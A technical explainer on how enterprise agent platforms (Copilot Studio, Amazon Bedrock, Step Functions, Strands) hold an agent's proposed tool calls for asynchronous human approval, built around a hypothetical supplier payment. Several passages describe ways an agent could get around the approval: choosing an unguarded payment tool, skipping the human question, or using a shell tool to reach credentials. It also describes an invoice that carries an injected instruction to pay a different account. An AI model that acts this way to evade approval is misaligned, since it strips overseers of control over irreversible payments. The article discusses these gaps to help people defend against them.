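# Asynchronous human approval steps in enterprise AI agent workflows

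## What an asynchronous approval step is

An asynchronous approval step is a point in an automated workflow where software holds an action that an AI agent has proposed, asks a person to approve or reject it, and waits for the answer. The wait may last minutes or days. The approver doesn't have to be the person using the agent. She may work in another department and answer an emailed request the next morning, long after the conversation that prompted it has ended. Companies add these steps before actions that could do harm if they are wrong or that are hard to reverse, such as payments, data deletions and messages to customers.

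Approval chains are older than AI agents, but agents can separate approving an action from executing it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes this change with an example from software development. A reviewer who approved a change to a program used to hold the login needed to execute it. With an agent, the agent's own process may hold the login while the reviewer reads the change somewhere else, so the change can go through without her. An approval step therefore has to be designed to make execution depend on approval.

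### Agents, tool calls and pending actions

An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function that a developer has made available to the model, for instance one that looks up an invoice, sends an email or starts a payment. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the function and gives a value for each of its parameters. The surrounding software, not the model, reads the call and runs the function. A call that pays a supplier has the same structure as the example in *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which names the function `getWeather`, gives the location "seattle" and the date 2024-09-15, and comes with a unique identifier used to match the result to the call.

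An approval step comes after the model writes a tool call and before the software runs it. A pending action is a specific tool call, with its parameters, that an agent has proposed and that has not yet run. For example, a pending payment specifies the amount, account and invoice, rather than just "pay the supplier." *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 systems and finds that most request approval for single commands or calls, while a few request one decision on a whole plan.

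An approval step holds a call because even a well-formed call can be wrong. An agent can pick the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong parameters (AWS, *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, April 2025). This hardly matters for a lookup, since the agent can try again. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) therefore sorts tools into three modes: "read" tools change nothing, "write" tools change data within the caller's own scope, and "commit" tools have effects that are irreversible or reach beyond that scope. In this design, "commit" tools always require a preview and may also require approval.

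The requester is the person or system on whose behalf the agent proposes the pending action. The approver is the person, group or model whose decision allows or blocks it. In a company, the approver is often someone who has never spoken to the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses "approver" more narrowly, for the user of a highly autonomous agent that consults them only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone.

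### The six-step cycle

In a hypothetical company, an accounts-payable agent reads incoming invoices, matches them with purchase orders and prepares the payments. On a Thursday afternoon, a clerk asks the agent to pay everything due that week. One invoice, for $18,400, is from a supplier whose bank details changed in the company's records two days earlier. The supplier may have switched banks, or someone may have impersonated the supplier to divert the money. The agent proposes to pay the invoice. The clerk is the requester, and a finance manager is the approver.

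An approval step takes this payment through six steps:

1. Propose: the agent produces a tool call with all its parameters.
2. Hold: the platform stops the call before it runs and saves it, along with whatever the workflow needs in order to continue.
3. Notify: the platform sends a request to the approver.
4. Decide: the approver approves or rejects.
5. Resume: the workflow continues from its saved state and either runs the action or drops it.
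6. Record: the system stores who decided what, and when.

Pan and Hou built the middle of this cycle into a business application with 85 tools. When the risk of a tool call exceeds a set threshold, their approval gate suspends the call, saves a snapshot of its parameters and asks for approval. The call runs only after someone approves it.

In the example, the proposed call includes the name of the payment tool, the supplier's number, the invoice number, the amount, the payment date and the destination account. The agent took the account from the supplier's record, so it is the new one, but nothing in the call shows that it is new.

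A rule then has to flag the call for approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends fixed logic for this, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead a second model that grades the risk. But fixed rules can miss risks too. Pan and Hou start from a risk level that the designer assigns to each tool and adjust it by seven factors. Under their table, the supplier payment would go up one level because nobody can undo it and down one because it affects a single entity, so its level would not change. None of the factors concerns a recent change in the underlying data. Suppose the invented company uses a simpler rule and holds every payment above $10,000. The platform stops the call and saves it.

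The finance manager receives a message. Since she took no part in the conversation, she knows only what the message and its links contain. AWS advises developers to store the full context of the decision before they send the notification. Elsewhere, it says a review request should include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run so far. The manager's message gives the supplier's name, the amount and the agent's statement that the invoice matches a purchase order. Whether it also mentions the changed bank details depends on whoever designed the message.

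She reads it at 9:10 on Friday and can approve or reject the payment. If she had been on holiday, the workflow would have waited for a decision until a set time, called the timeout, and then applied the default outcome to the payment.

If she approves, her answer has to reach the right workflow. A common method is to use a task token, an identifier that the paused workflow issues and the approval application must return before the workflow can continue. In AWS's version, the reviewer presses a button in the application, which holds the credentials and sends the token back for her. The workflow then loads the saved call and makes the payment, more than 16 hours after the agent proposed it.

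The last step is to record the decision. AWS asks for the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation under review, the decision and any escalation to other reviewers. Many logs contain less than this. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that an entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved. In the supplier case, an entry with only the manager's name and the time would not show an auditor whether she had agreed to a payment into the old account or the new one, which is the fact the auditor most needs if the payment later turns out to be fraudulent.

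### Synchronous and asynchronous approval

The same six steps can run in ten seconds while the person who asked for the action watches the screen. That case differs from the supplier payment in where the waiting state is kept and whether the approver is in the conversation.

In synchronous approval, the agent waits within a live session for the person using it to approve an action. The usual form is user confirmation, a yes or no question asked before the action runs. For example, when an employee asks AWS's demonstration holiday-booking agent for three days off, the application displays the request with one button to confirm it and one to reject it. Microsoft has announced a similar feature for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. A roadmap entry that Microsoft (2026) published on 1 September describes a setting for each tool that pauses the call and lets a person approve it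 once, approve it for the session or deny it, inside the channel where the agent runs. The entry listed the feature as "in development", with general availability planned for the same month.

User confirmation is a good defence against misunderstanding, because the employee knows which days she wants, but it does not add a second reviewer. If the clerk confirmed the $18,400 payment in the chat, that would show only that the clerk wanted the invoice paid, which was already clear. It would not involve anyone with a reason to question the bank details.

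In asynchronous approval, the workflow suspends itself and saves its state in a durable store, so the decision can come much later and from someone outside the conversation. *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (2026), a study of what a server should keep in memory while an agent waits, cites traces of coding agents in which the median tool call took 1.10 seconds. For human approvals, it gives an expected wait of minutes to hours and uses 30 minutes as its reference. Cloudflare, which sells infrastructure for running agents, gives a typical wait of minutes for a question put to the user through a connected tool server, and of "months or years" for an approval built into a durable workflow.

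A program that pauses for a second can keep its state in working memory, but one that pauses overnight or for a month has to keep it somewhere else, because servers restart and sessions expire. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) explains that in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, a case paused for review can never finish without the component that saves the workflow's state, because there is nothing to resume. Saving the state is not enough on its own. In the tests reported in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026), the pending work was lost when the store was empty. When the store was intact but the approval arrived on a different conversation thread from the request, both threads' requests stayed pending despite the approval.

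The two criteria usually go together, but not always. A user who closes the chat and returns the next day to the same stored question is still the person in the conversation, but her approval is asynchronous. Creatio, a maker of business software, has a separate setting for who approves. Under "self-confirmation", the person chatting with the agent answers, while "delegated approval", the default, sends the request elsewhere. Storing the question makes a long wait possible. If the approver is outside the conversation, someone also has to find her, tell her what is at stake and decide how long to wait for her.

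### Four product families

The large enterprise platforms offer different forms of approval. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an agent flow is a fixed sequence of steps that an agent or an event can start. The flow pauses until a designated approver answers in Teams, Outlook or the Power Automate portal, according to *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* (Microsoft, March 2026 version). Amazon Bedrock Agents offers user confirmation and also return of control, which passes the proposed call to the customer's application instead of running it. ServiceNow offers supervised execution, a setting on an agent's tool that requires human oversight when the tool acts, according to *Add tools and information to an AI agent* (ServiceNow, as of 10 September 2026). Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff* (March 2026) describes handoff in Agentforce, the transfer of a whole conversation from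 the agent to a person.

Amazon Bedrock Agents is now called Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic, and AWS closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. Existing customers can keep using it, and AWS directs new work to a successor, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore.

### Four questions for judging an approval step

Products that all advertise human approval can differ in almost everything that matters to the finance manager: who decides, what information they have, the deadline, and exactly which action the decision covers.

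*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* sorts approval designs along six dimensions: what the user approves, at what granularity, what triggers the question, which answers are available, how the design limits fatigue, and how much information about the action the user gets. The dimensions don't include who approves or by when. That is reasonable for a prompt on the user's own screen, because the approver is already there and the agent can wait. Once the request leaves the conversation, the design has to specify both. In the supplier case, the company has to choose between the clerk's own manager and someone who can telephone the supplier, and decide what happens to the invoice if no one answers by the end of Friday.

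The question about information is whether the manager sees only a supplier's name and an amount, or also sees that the supplier's bank account changed on Tuesday. The question about the action is whether the payment call that runs hours after her approval has the same amount and account as the one she read.

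## How Copilot Studio and Power Automate wait for an approval

In Copilot Studio, the agent starts an agent flow like any other tool, and the flow waits for the approver. The flow's approval functions build on those of Power Automate, Microsoft's general product for automating business processes, where automations are called cloud flows. Microsoft now also calls agent flows "workflows", and it calls the people who build agents and flows "makers".

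### An expense claim from chat to decision

Microsoft's *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)*, a training exercise for makers, shows how to build the whole process for an expense claim. When an employee tells the agent she wants to submit an expense report, the agent shows her a form for the date, amount, category and reason, and asks for a receipt. It then calls an agent flow with these values, her name and her email address. The test claim is for €343 in meals, with "Team bonding" as the reason.

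The flow fetches the company's expense policy, extracts the receipt from the incoming data and sends an empty reply to the agent. The agent thanks the employee and tells her to expect an email. Meanwhile the flow reaches the "Run a multistage approval" action, which starts the approval and pauses the later steps until it ends. A language model first checks the claim against the policy. A condition then approves the claim if the amount is €300 or less, and otherwise sends it to a manager. In the exercise the manager answers from an email in Outlook rather than in Teams or the Power Automate portal.

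Once the manager decides, the flow resumes and runs an action named "Execute Agent". This starts the agent again with a short text containing the outcome, the employee's name and address, and the amount. The agent then writes the employee an email with the result. The agent's activity log shows two runs, one for the chat and one for the email, while the flow has run only once.

The exercise doesn't include a payment. To make a payment depend on the approval, the maker would have to add it to the flow after the approval, in a branch that runs only if the outcome is "approved". This branch is necessary because the flow also continues after a rejection. The exercise relies on this so that the agent can email employees whose claims the manager rejected. Checking only that nobody rejected the request would not be enough, because Microsoft's list of known issues gives three possible final states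 for an ordinary approval (approved, rejected and cancelled), and a cancelled request should not trigger a payment.

### How long the agent waits for the flow

The empty reply is needed because an agent in conversation waits only briefly for a flow to respond. Microsoft publishes two figures for this wait. *Combining Agent Flows with Agents*, a guide to common faults, gives a limit of 100 seconds, after which the call fails with the error `FlowActionTimedOut`. *Speed up agent flow execution with express mode (preview)* gives a limit of two minutes. A flow that replies within 100 seconds meets both limits.

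Few approvers will answer that fast, so the guide concludes that a conversation cannot call a multistage approval and wait for the result. It recommends splitting the flow at the "Respond to the agent" action, with short tasks before it and the approval after it. Once the flow has replied, the agent continues the conversation while the flow handles the approval. A flow run can last up to 30 days, according to Microsoft's *Modify an existing flow to use with an agent*.

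After the approver decides, "Execute Agent" starts the agent again in a new session, which does not continue the original chat. The guide advises makers to pass the original conversation's identifier to the flow at the start and return it with the result, so that the two sessions can be matched. It also tells them to write instructions for both sessions. In the supplier example, the agent has no result to report until Friday, so its first message to the clerk on Thursday has to make clear that the payment is waiting for approval.

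The guide covers "classic agents", which predate Microsoft's June 2026 rebuild of Copilot Studio. They coexist with the new kind, according to Collab365's *Microsoft rebuilds Copilot Studio for multi-step agents*. Microsoft's *Asynchronous response support for agent flows* describes a newer option, available since May 2026 in environments (separate spaces for a company's agents, flows and data) that run on new infrastructure. If the maker turns on the "Asynchronous response" setting, the flow can run past two minutes and reply when it finishes. The older guide requires this setting to be off, because otherwise the flow does not appear among the agent's tools. The correct setting therefore depends on the environment.

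Microsoft fully supports the newer option, the delayed reply, in Teams. It has not formally tested the feature in most other channels and does not support it in Microsoft 365 Copilot or over the telephone. If the user sends another message before the flow finishes, the agent answers that message without waiting for the flow. A clerk whose request waits overnight will probably have sent another message by morning, so a separate email, as in the expense exercise, is a more dependable way to tell her the outcome.

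In an environment without this option, the agent might immediately receive a "flow completed" reply while the flow is still running. If the flow contains an approval, the agent could then tell the clerk that the supplier has received the money even though the finance manager has not opened the request.

### Four ways to put a question to a person

Copilot Studio and Power Automate have four mechanisms for involving a person, and only two of them produce an approval in the ordinary sense.

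| Mechanism | Who answers | Possible answers | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard approval | Approvers whom the maker names | Approve or reject, or choices the maker defines | The flow continues with the outcome |
| Multistage approval | People or an AI model, one stage at a time | Approve or reject | The process moves to another stage or ends |
| Request for information | The first of the named people to reply | Text, number, date, email address, yes or no | Later actions can use the values |
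| "Ask the end user before running" | The person in the chat | Confirm or decline | One tool runs or does not run |

A standard approval is a single request for a decision, which suits the supplier payment if one finance manager's answer is enough. Power Automate notifies the approver by email by default, and the maker can also have the flow post a card in Teams. A multistage approval chains several such decisions and can include conditions between them.

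A request for information pauses the flow in the same way while someone supplies facts. In the insurance claim example in Microsoft's *Request information from human review*, an assessor receives an email with fields for the inspection date, a summary and the amount of damage. When the assessor submits the form, the flow resumes and passes the values to a later approval. The maker can make fields optional or offer a list of answers. The flow sends requests only through Outlook and only to people within the company's Microsoft tenant, and it ignores every reply after the first.

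In the supplier case, such a request could ask someone in accounts payable whether she has phoned the supplier about the new bank account, when, and whom she spoke to. The flow could then show her answers to the finance manager. If she answers "no", the flow receives that value and moves on to the next action, so her answer blocks the payment only if the maker has added a condition that checks for it.

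The fourth mechanism is user confirmation, a setting on each tool that is off by default. Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents* gives its current name as "Ask the end user before running". Microsoft's *Use plugin actions in Copilot Studio (preview)* describes an earlier version called "Ask the user before running this action". A maker who turns the setting on can write her own question. Microsoft recommends it for sensitive or regulated work and for changes an agent makes on a user's behalf.

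Confirmation also lets the user correct the agent. In an example from the earlier version, a user asks for the weather in Orlando and changes the city to Seattle when the agent asks for confirmation. By contrast, a finance manager who receives an ordinary approval request can only accept or refuse it. The two mechanisms can work together. When the tool is an agent flow that contains an approval, the clerk first confirms that she wants to start it, and the finance manager later decides whether the payment goes out.

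### Stages, conditions and default routing

A multistage approval consists of manual stages, AI stages and conditions. In a manual stage, the maker writes a title and the details of the request, names the approvers and chooses between two types, "First to respond", where the first answer decides the stage, and "Everyone must approve", where every approver must agree. The choice affects delay as well as scrutiny. With three finance managers as approvers, the first type needs only one of them to be at work, while the second delays the payment if any of them is on holiday.

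By default, an approval moves the process to the next stage, and a rejection ends the whole process as rejected. A condition between two stages can change this. It tests a value and, depending on the result, continues to the next stage, jumps to another stage, or ends the process as approved or rejected.

Microsoft illustrates the routing with an expense approval that has four stages and a condition. An AI stage first screens each expense. If the AI stage passes it, the condition checks whether the amount is more than $5,000. Larger expenses go to a manager, then to an AI stage that checks the budget, and finally to the finance department. A rejection at any stage ends the process. Expenses of $5,000 or less are approved right after the condition, without human review.

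When an AI stage cannot reach a decision, the workflow continues to the next step by default, as if the stage had approved the request. In Microsoft's example, the step after the first AI stage is the condition on the amount. Under these defaults, a $400 expense that the model could not judge would pass to the condition and end as approved, although neither a model nor a person had approved it. A maker can prevent this by sending undecided cases to a manual stage.

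Conditions can test only values that the flow has supplied. The left side of a condition has to be an "input", a named slot in the approval that the maker fills with a value from the flow. Suppose the finance department wants a second reviewer whenever a supplier's bank details have changed in the past 30 days. The approval process can't access the supplier's record, so the flow has to look up the date of the last change, check whether it falls within 30 days, and pass the answer to the approval as a yes-or-no input. Without that lookup, the $18,400 payment follows the same route as any other invoice of its size.

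### Whether multistage approvals are still in preview

Microsoft's statements on the release status of multistage approvals conflict. Microsoft launched the feature as a public preview under the name "advanced approvals". *Build multistage approvals* (2025), a Microsoft customer notice dated 16 September, dated the preview to May 2025 and set general availability for 15 October 2025. A Microsoft release plan also listed October.

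More than five months after that date, the March 2026 documentation still labels manual stages, AI stages and conditions as preview features, which it warns are not meant for production use. Microsoft's reference page for the connector that contains the feature, also from March, includes "(preview)" in the action's name. *Automating Training Request Approvals Using AI in Microsoft Copilot Studio* (2026), a 3 April walkthrough by the Microsoft partner Inogic, describes the feature as "currently in preview".

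The evidence suggests that multistage approvals were still a preview feature as of early April 2026. Several later sources agree on this, so the preview label is unlikely to be an oversight on a single page, and the September notice only stated a plan. For a control on real payments, a standard approval is the more cautious choice, because Microsoft does not attach the same warning to it. The request for information may have left preview by May. The connector page labelled it as preview in March, but its own documentation from May does not.

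### The approval record and the waiting run

An approval and the flow run that waits for it are separate objects. Dataverse, the database behind Microsoft's business applications, stores the approval's status. The waiting run belongs to the flow service, and makers can inspect it in the flow's Activity tab. Because the two are separate, an approval can remain after its run has ended. In Microsoft's example, a run fails because it has waited longer than 28 days, but the approval stays in the approver's list until the requester or an administrator deletes it.

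Notifications can also become outdated. If a flow has posted a card in Teams and the manager answers by email, the card does not update, so a colleague who looks at it later may think the request is still open. Microsoft suggests turning off the default email so that the manager has one less place to answer.

The separation also causes a race, a fault that depends on which of two events happens first. Power Automate lets a maker split a standard approval into two actions, "Create an approval" and "Wait for an approval", and put other work between them. For instance, the flow might create the supplier approval at 9:10:00 and then spend 40 seconds on a database query. The finance manager approves the request at 9:10:20. When the flow reaches the wait action at 9:10:40, the response has already arrived. The flow can stay stuck there even though the approval record shows that the manager said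 yes.

This fault can leave an approved payment unpaid, but it does not release an unapproved one. It is hard for the approver to notice because her part of the process looks complete. As a workaround, Microsoft suggests that the maker either place the two actions close together, which shortens the interval in which the fault can occur but does not remove it, or have the flow change the approval's status in Dataverse before the wait action. Microsoft describes this race only for flows that create the request and wait for it in separate actions. "Run a multistage approval" does both in a single action.

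### What the approval protects

An approval action holds back only the actions that come after it in the same flow, so everything before it has already run when the approver receives the request. This is harmless in the expense exercise, where the earlier actions only fetch a policy, read a receipt and send an empty reply. In a payment flow it could be expensive, because money could be sent before anyone approves it. The advice to put short tasks before the reply to the agent and long ones after it makes this mistake easier to make, since a call to a payment system is usually short. The payment has to come after the approval even if the call is short.

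The approval also doesn't affect an agent's other tools. Suppose the accounts-payable agent has a flow that pays suppliers after approval and a direct payment tool for small refunds. By default, a Copilot Studio agent can use any of its tools at any time, and it selects them mainly by their descriptions. The model could therefore select the refund tool for the $18,400 invoice. The flow would never start, so the finance manager would receive no request and the approval history would not record the payment. An instruction to use the flow for supplier invoices makes this mistake less likely, but it remains possible because the model still chooses the tool.

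The same weakness appears when the question to the human is itself a tool. Microsoft lets makers add the request for information directly to an agent, and suggests it for cases such as confirming procurement orders. If the agent has a separate tool for placing orders, the model can call that tool before the answer arrives or without sending the question at all. In a flow, by contrast, the actions run in a fixed sequence and the model cannot skip one.

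The most direct remedy is to remove the agent's refund tool and keep the payment step in the flow, after the approval. If the agent needs the tool, the maker can restrict it to run only when a scripted part of the conversation calls it. The planned setting that pauses individual tool calls would also help. According to Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026), it works independently of the agent's instructions, so the model could not bypass the pause. However, a second payment tool, or a second agent with the same tool, would need its own setting, and the person asked to approve the call may be the clerk.

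A company can also use credentials to keep an agent from bypassing the approval. According to the guide to agent flows, the credentials an agent uses to start a flow are separate from those used by each action inside it. A company can therefore keep its connection to the payment system inside the flow and give the agent no other access to that system. The agent can then pay a supplier only by starting the flow, and the payment runs only if it is approved. This holds as long as nobody alters the flow. Sharing an agent with another maker as an editor also gives that person access to the flows it uses, so someone given editing rights to improve the agent's conversation may also be able to change the approval step.

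## How Amazon Bedrock hands a pending action to the application

Copilot Studio sends the finance manager a request and waits for her answer. Amazon Bedrock Agents, now called Agents Classic, instead stops before the payment and passes the proposed call to the customer's own application, the program through which the clerk talks to the agent. The customer's code determines what happens next.

### Return of control, field by field

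An agent in Agents Classic gets its tools from action groups, which are sets of functions that share one setting for how to run them. Usually the setting points to a Lambda function, a piece of the customer's code that AWS runs on demand, and the agent's calls go straight there. To use return of control for the whole group instead, the developer sets the field `customControl` to `RETURN_CONTROL`, as AWS's *Add an action group to your agent in Amazon Bedrock* explains.

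Suppose the accounts-payable agent has an action group called `SupplierPayments` with one function, `paySupplier`. The function takes the supplier's number, the invoice number, the amount, the payment date and the destination account. These five parameters are as many as AWS's function format allows. On Thursday afternoon the application sends the clerk's words to the agent in an `InvokeAgent` request. The agent decides to pay the invoice, and the response contains this:

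```
{
  "returnControl": {
    "invocationId": "7c1e-example",
    "invocationInputs": [{
      "functionInvocationInput": {
        "actionGroup": "SupplierPayments",
        "function": "paySupplier",
        "parameters": [
          {"name": "supplierId", "type": "string", "value": "S-2093"},
          {"name": "invoiceId", "type": "string", "value": "INV-7715"},
          {"name": "amount", "type": "number", "value": "18400"},
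          {"name": "payDate", "type": "string", "value": "2026-10-09"},
          {"name": "account", "type": "string", "value": "NEW-4471"}
        ]
      }
    }]
  }
}
```

The field `invocationInputs` holds the pending action, and `invocationId` is the identifier that ties a later result to it. No money has moved. The application can run the call as it stands, change it or refuse it. It reports the outcome in the `returnControlInvocationResults` field of its next `InvokeAgent` request:

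```
{
  "sessionState": {
    "invocationId": "7c1e-example",
    "returnControlInvocationResults": [{
      "functionResult": {
        "actionGroup": "SupplierPayments",
        "function": "paySupplier",
        "responseBody": {
          "TEXT": {"body": "Finance approved. Payment scheduled for 9 October."}
        }
      }
    }]
  }
}
```

This request must go to the same session and repeat the same `invocationId` and action group. The agent then uses the text the application supplies to continue its work or answer the clerk, but nothing in the exchange lets the agent check that text. If the application reports a payment that the bank later rejects, the agent will give the clerk incorrect information.

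The application returns a refusal the same way, as text in the result. It can't add the refusal as a new message from the user, because AWS ignores the ordinary message field, `inputText`, when a request contains results. A separate field, `responseState`, covers failed calls, but neither of its values means that an approver refused. According to AWS's *FunctionResult*, `FAILURE` makes the whole request fail with an error, and `REPROMPT` sends the response back to the model.

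One `invocationId` can cover one to five calls, according to AWS's *ReturnControlPayload*. The clerk asked the agent to pay everything due that week, so the response could contain the $18,400 payment and four others. If the application stored the manager's approval under the `invocationId` alone, its record would not show which of the five payments she had approved. The application needs to store each call's parameters with the decision on that call.

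When a supervisor agent delegates work to other agents, the response also includes the `agentId` and `collaboratorName` of the agent that proposed the call. The application has to send the `agentId` back with the result so that the supervisor can pass the result to the right agent.

### User confirmation and how it differs

A developer can turn on user confirmation for a single function by setting `requireConfirmation` to `ENABLED`. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends it as a defence against prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. For example, a fraudulent invoice might include a line telling the agent to pay a different account, and a confirmation question gives the clerk a chance to notice.

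The pending action reaches the application in the same `returnControl` structure as before. The application displays the action and sends back `CONFIRM` or `DENY` in the `confirmationState` field. The agent runs the function, with the parameters the application displayed, only if it receives `CONFIRM`.

| | User confirmation | Return of control |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the setting | One function | A whole action group |
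| What the application sends back | `CONFIRM` or `DENY` | The result of the call |
| Can the application change the parameters? | No | Yes |
| What runs the call | The agent | The application |

A developer can apparently request both user confirmation and a result for the same call. Each pending call can carry a field that specifies what the agent needs back, and AWS's *FunctionInvocationInput* lists its possible values as `RESULT`, `USER_CONFIRMATION` and `USER_CONFIRMATION_AND_RESULT`.

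A user can change a call after the agent returns control, but the agent doesn't check the new values. In AWS's holiday-booking example, an employee with five days of leave asks for three. The agent checks her balance and returns control, and the application shows her a form with the number of days and the start date. If she changes the three to 100, the booking system has to reject the request because the agent doesn't check again. Likewise, if the finance manager reviewing the supplier payment replaces the new account number with the old one, the application or the payment system has to validate the corrected payment, because the agent checked only the original.

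The wider scope of return of control also creates more work for the application. If a harmless function such as `lookUpInvoice` is in the same action group as `paySupplier`, the application has to run every lookup too, even though lookups need no approval. AWS's example avoids this by putting the function that reads leave balances in a different action group from the function that requests leave. A company can separate invoice lookups from payments in the same way.

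### What the application still has to do

Both features deliver a pending action to the application and accept an answer from it, but neither is an approval system. At that point, the finance manager doesn't know the payment exists. The customer has to write the code that picks her as the approver, sends her the request and displays it, tracks the time, and stores her decision. AWS's security guidance explicitly leaves timeouts and escalation to the calling application.

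The answer is a function result with fields for the action group, the function, the agent, the confirmation, the failure state and the response text. It has no fields for who made the decision, when or why. An agent that receives `CONFIRM` will make the payment whether the answer came from the finance manager, the clerk or a bug in the application.

AWS says both features are better suited to interactive use, where the end user of the application is also the approver. That describes an employee confirming her own holiday, but not the finance manager, who never opens the clerk's application. The customer could extend the application to email her and keep the `invocationId` overnight, but the agent's session has an idle time limit and might expire before she answers on Friday morning.

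### Task tokens for a separate reviewer

For asynchronous workflows with separate reviewers, AWS recommends Step Functions, its service for running workflows made of defined steps. A callback pattern, `.waitForTaskToken`, makes the workflow wait. When the supplier payment's workflow reaches a step with this setting, Step Functions generates a task token, and the step sends it out with the payment details. The workflow then pauses. If no timeout is set, it can wait indefinitely for the token to come back, according to *Wait for callback*, a sample AWS workflow from Serverless Land.

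The token goes to an approval application that the customer builds. AWS suggests channels such as a message queue that the application reads, an email to the reviewer or a direct web request to the application. After the finance manager decides, the application calls one of two Step Functions operations with the token. `SendTaskSuccess` marks the waiting step as successful, and the workflow continues to the payment. `SendTaskFailure` marks it as failed, and the workflow can take another branch, such as one that notifies the clerk of the refusal.

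Serverless Land's *Human in the Loop (AWS CDK)* offers a simpler version without a separate screen. The reviewer gets an email with one link to approve and one to reject, each containing the token. Clicking a link starts a Lambda function that makes the matching call to Step Functions. This takes less work to build, but anyone who receives a forwarded copy of the email could release the $18,400 unless the company also checks who is clicking. In AWS's main design, the reviewer has to sign in first.

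Step Functions can log the run if the customer turns logging on, but the approval application has to add the reviewer's identity and reasons. The service pauses the workflow and resumes it, while the company still has to choose the approver and build the review screen.

A company with an agent in Agents Classic can combine this pattern with return of control. When the application receives the `paySupplier` call, it starts a Step Functions workflow with the five parameters and immediately returns a result such as "Submitted to finance for approval". The agent tells the clerk, and the chat can end. On Friday the manager's approval resumes the workflow, which makes the payment from the saved parameters. The payment doesn't depend on the agent's session, and the model can't rewrite the call between approval and payment. The clerk needs a separate message about the outcome, as in the Copilot Studio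 expense exercise.

### Inline functions in AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the successor to Agents Classic, includes a managed harness that runs an agent using the model, instructions and tools the developer declares. AWS's table of equivalents lists inline function tools as the harness's equivalent of return of control, but has no row for user confirmation. Customers who rely on user confirmation will probably have to rebuild the yes-or-no question as an inline function.

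An inline function is a tool that the developer describes to the model but that runs in the customer's own code. When the model calls it, the harness pauses and returns the call with an identifier, `toolUseId`, and the stop reason `tool_use`. The application sends back a result with the same identifier in the same session. According to AWS's *Tools*, as of October 2026, the harness keeps the original call in the session and ignores any copy that the application sends with the result. A duplicate, stale or replayed result cannot resume the agent. If the finance manager clicks "approve" twice, the agent continues only once. However, the payment runs in the customer's code, so that code needs its own protection against paying twice.

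AWS's example of an inline function is `approve_purchase`, which takes an item and an amount and is described as "Request human approval for a purchase." The user asks the agent to find a mechanical keyboard for under $200 and request approval. If the agent also has a tool that makes purchases, the model can use it without requesting approval, just as it can skip Copilot Studio's request for information. It is safer to make the payment itself the inline function. The model then calls `paySupplier`, and the harness passes the call to the customer's code, which pays only after the manager approves.

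Even then, the agent must have no other route to the payment system. By default, every session in the harness includes a tool that runs operating-system commands. If the session could reach the payment system's credentials, the model might use that tool to pay the supplier directly. A developer can remove the tool with the `allowedTools` setting, which limits which tools the model can use. The setting doesn't cover a separate AWS operation that runs commands in the session without involving the model. AWS advises customers who want to block these commands to withhold permission for that operation.

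Step Functions can also start an agent in the harness as one step of a workflow, but this step cannot wait for a task token, according to AWS's *Invoke Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness with Step Functions*. The approval therefore has to be a separate step after the agent's. The agent's step returns the text of its last message but not its tool calls, so if the agent stops at `paySupplier`, the workflow receives the stop reason `tool_use` without the amount or the account. To pass the exact tool call to the finance manager, a company would have to invoke the harness from its own code, which receives the parameters, and start the approval from there.

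### Asynchronous tasks in the runtime

Customers who write their own agent code can host it on AgentCore Runtime, where an agent can acknowledge a request at once, continue working in the background for minutes or hours, and let the user check back later. The code calls `add_async_task` when the background work starts and `complete_async_task` when it ends. In between, the agent reports its status as `HealthyBusy`, meaning it is still working. The code that waits for the reviewer must run separately from the code that answers the runtime's status checks, or the runtime will eventually end the session. AWS considers background work useful when several reviewers must agree and collecting their answers takes a long time.

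An asynchronous task tracks the wait for a decision but doesn't obtain one. AWS says the task typically waits for an external signal, such as a Step Functions callback. The company still needs the approval application and a way to notify the finance manager.

### Interrupts in Strands

Strands Agents, a framework for building agents in Python or TypeScript, lets developers put the pause in the agent's own code. They usually put it in a hook, a function that runs at a fixed point in the agent's cycle, such as just before each tool call. For the supplier payment, the hook could check whether the tool is `paySupplier` and the amount is above $10,000. If so, it raises an interrupt with the payment details attached, and the agent stops. The application receives the interrupt with an identifier, which it later uses to return the manager's answer. The hook then runs again with her answer and either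 lets the call proceed or cancels it. Unlike `approve_purchase`, which the model could skip, the hook runs before every tool call the model makes.

When a model proposes several calls at once, Strands pauses only those that a hook interrupts and runs the rest. If the agent proposes the payment together with an email telling the supplier the money is on its way, the email goes out while the payment is still waiting. The developer can avoid this with a different hook, `BeforeToolsEvent`, which pauses the whole batch until someone answers.

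For an overnight wait, the developer adds a session manager, which saves the interrupted state so that a new instance of the agent can load it. In *I tried out the Human in the Loop handler for Strands Agents*, Jinno (2026) tested this on 22 July with AgentCore's memory service as the store. He asked an agent to delete a file, and destroyed the agent after the approval handler interrupted it. A second agent with the same session identifier loaded the saved state, accepted the approval and ran the tool, which only pretended to delete the file. The test supports the claim that a pending action can remain available after the process that proposed it ends. It didn't include a long wait, because a single script ran both halves.

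Jinno also tested a refusal. The agent didn't delete the file, but it asked the user whether it could. In a payment workflow, the clerk might answer yes, causing the agent to propose the same payment again. The hook would interrupt the agent a second time, so the finance manager could receive a request she has already rejected. A developer who wants one refusal to be final has to add code that recognises the repeated payment.

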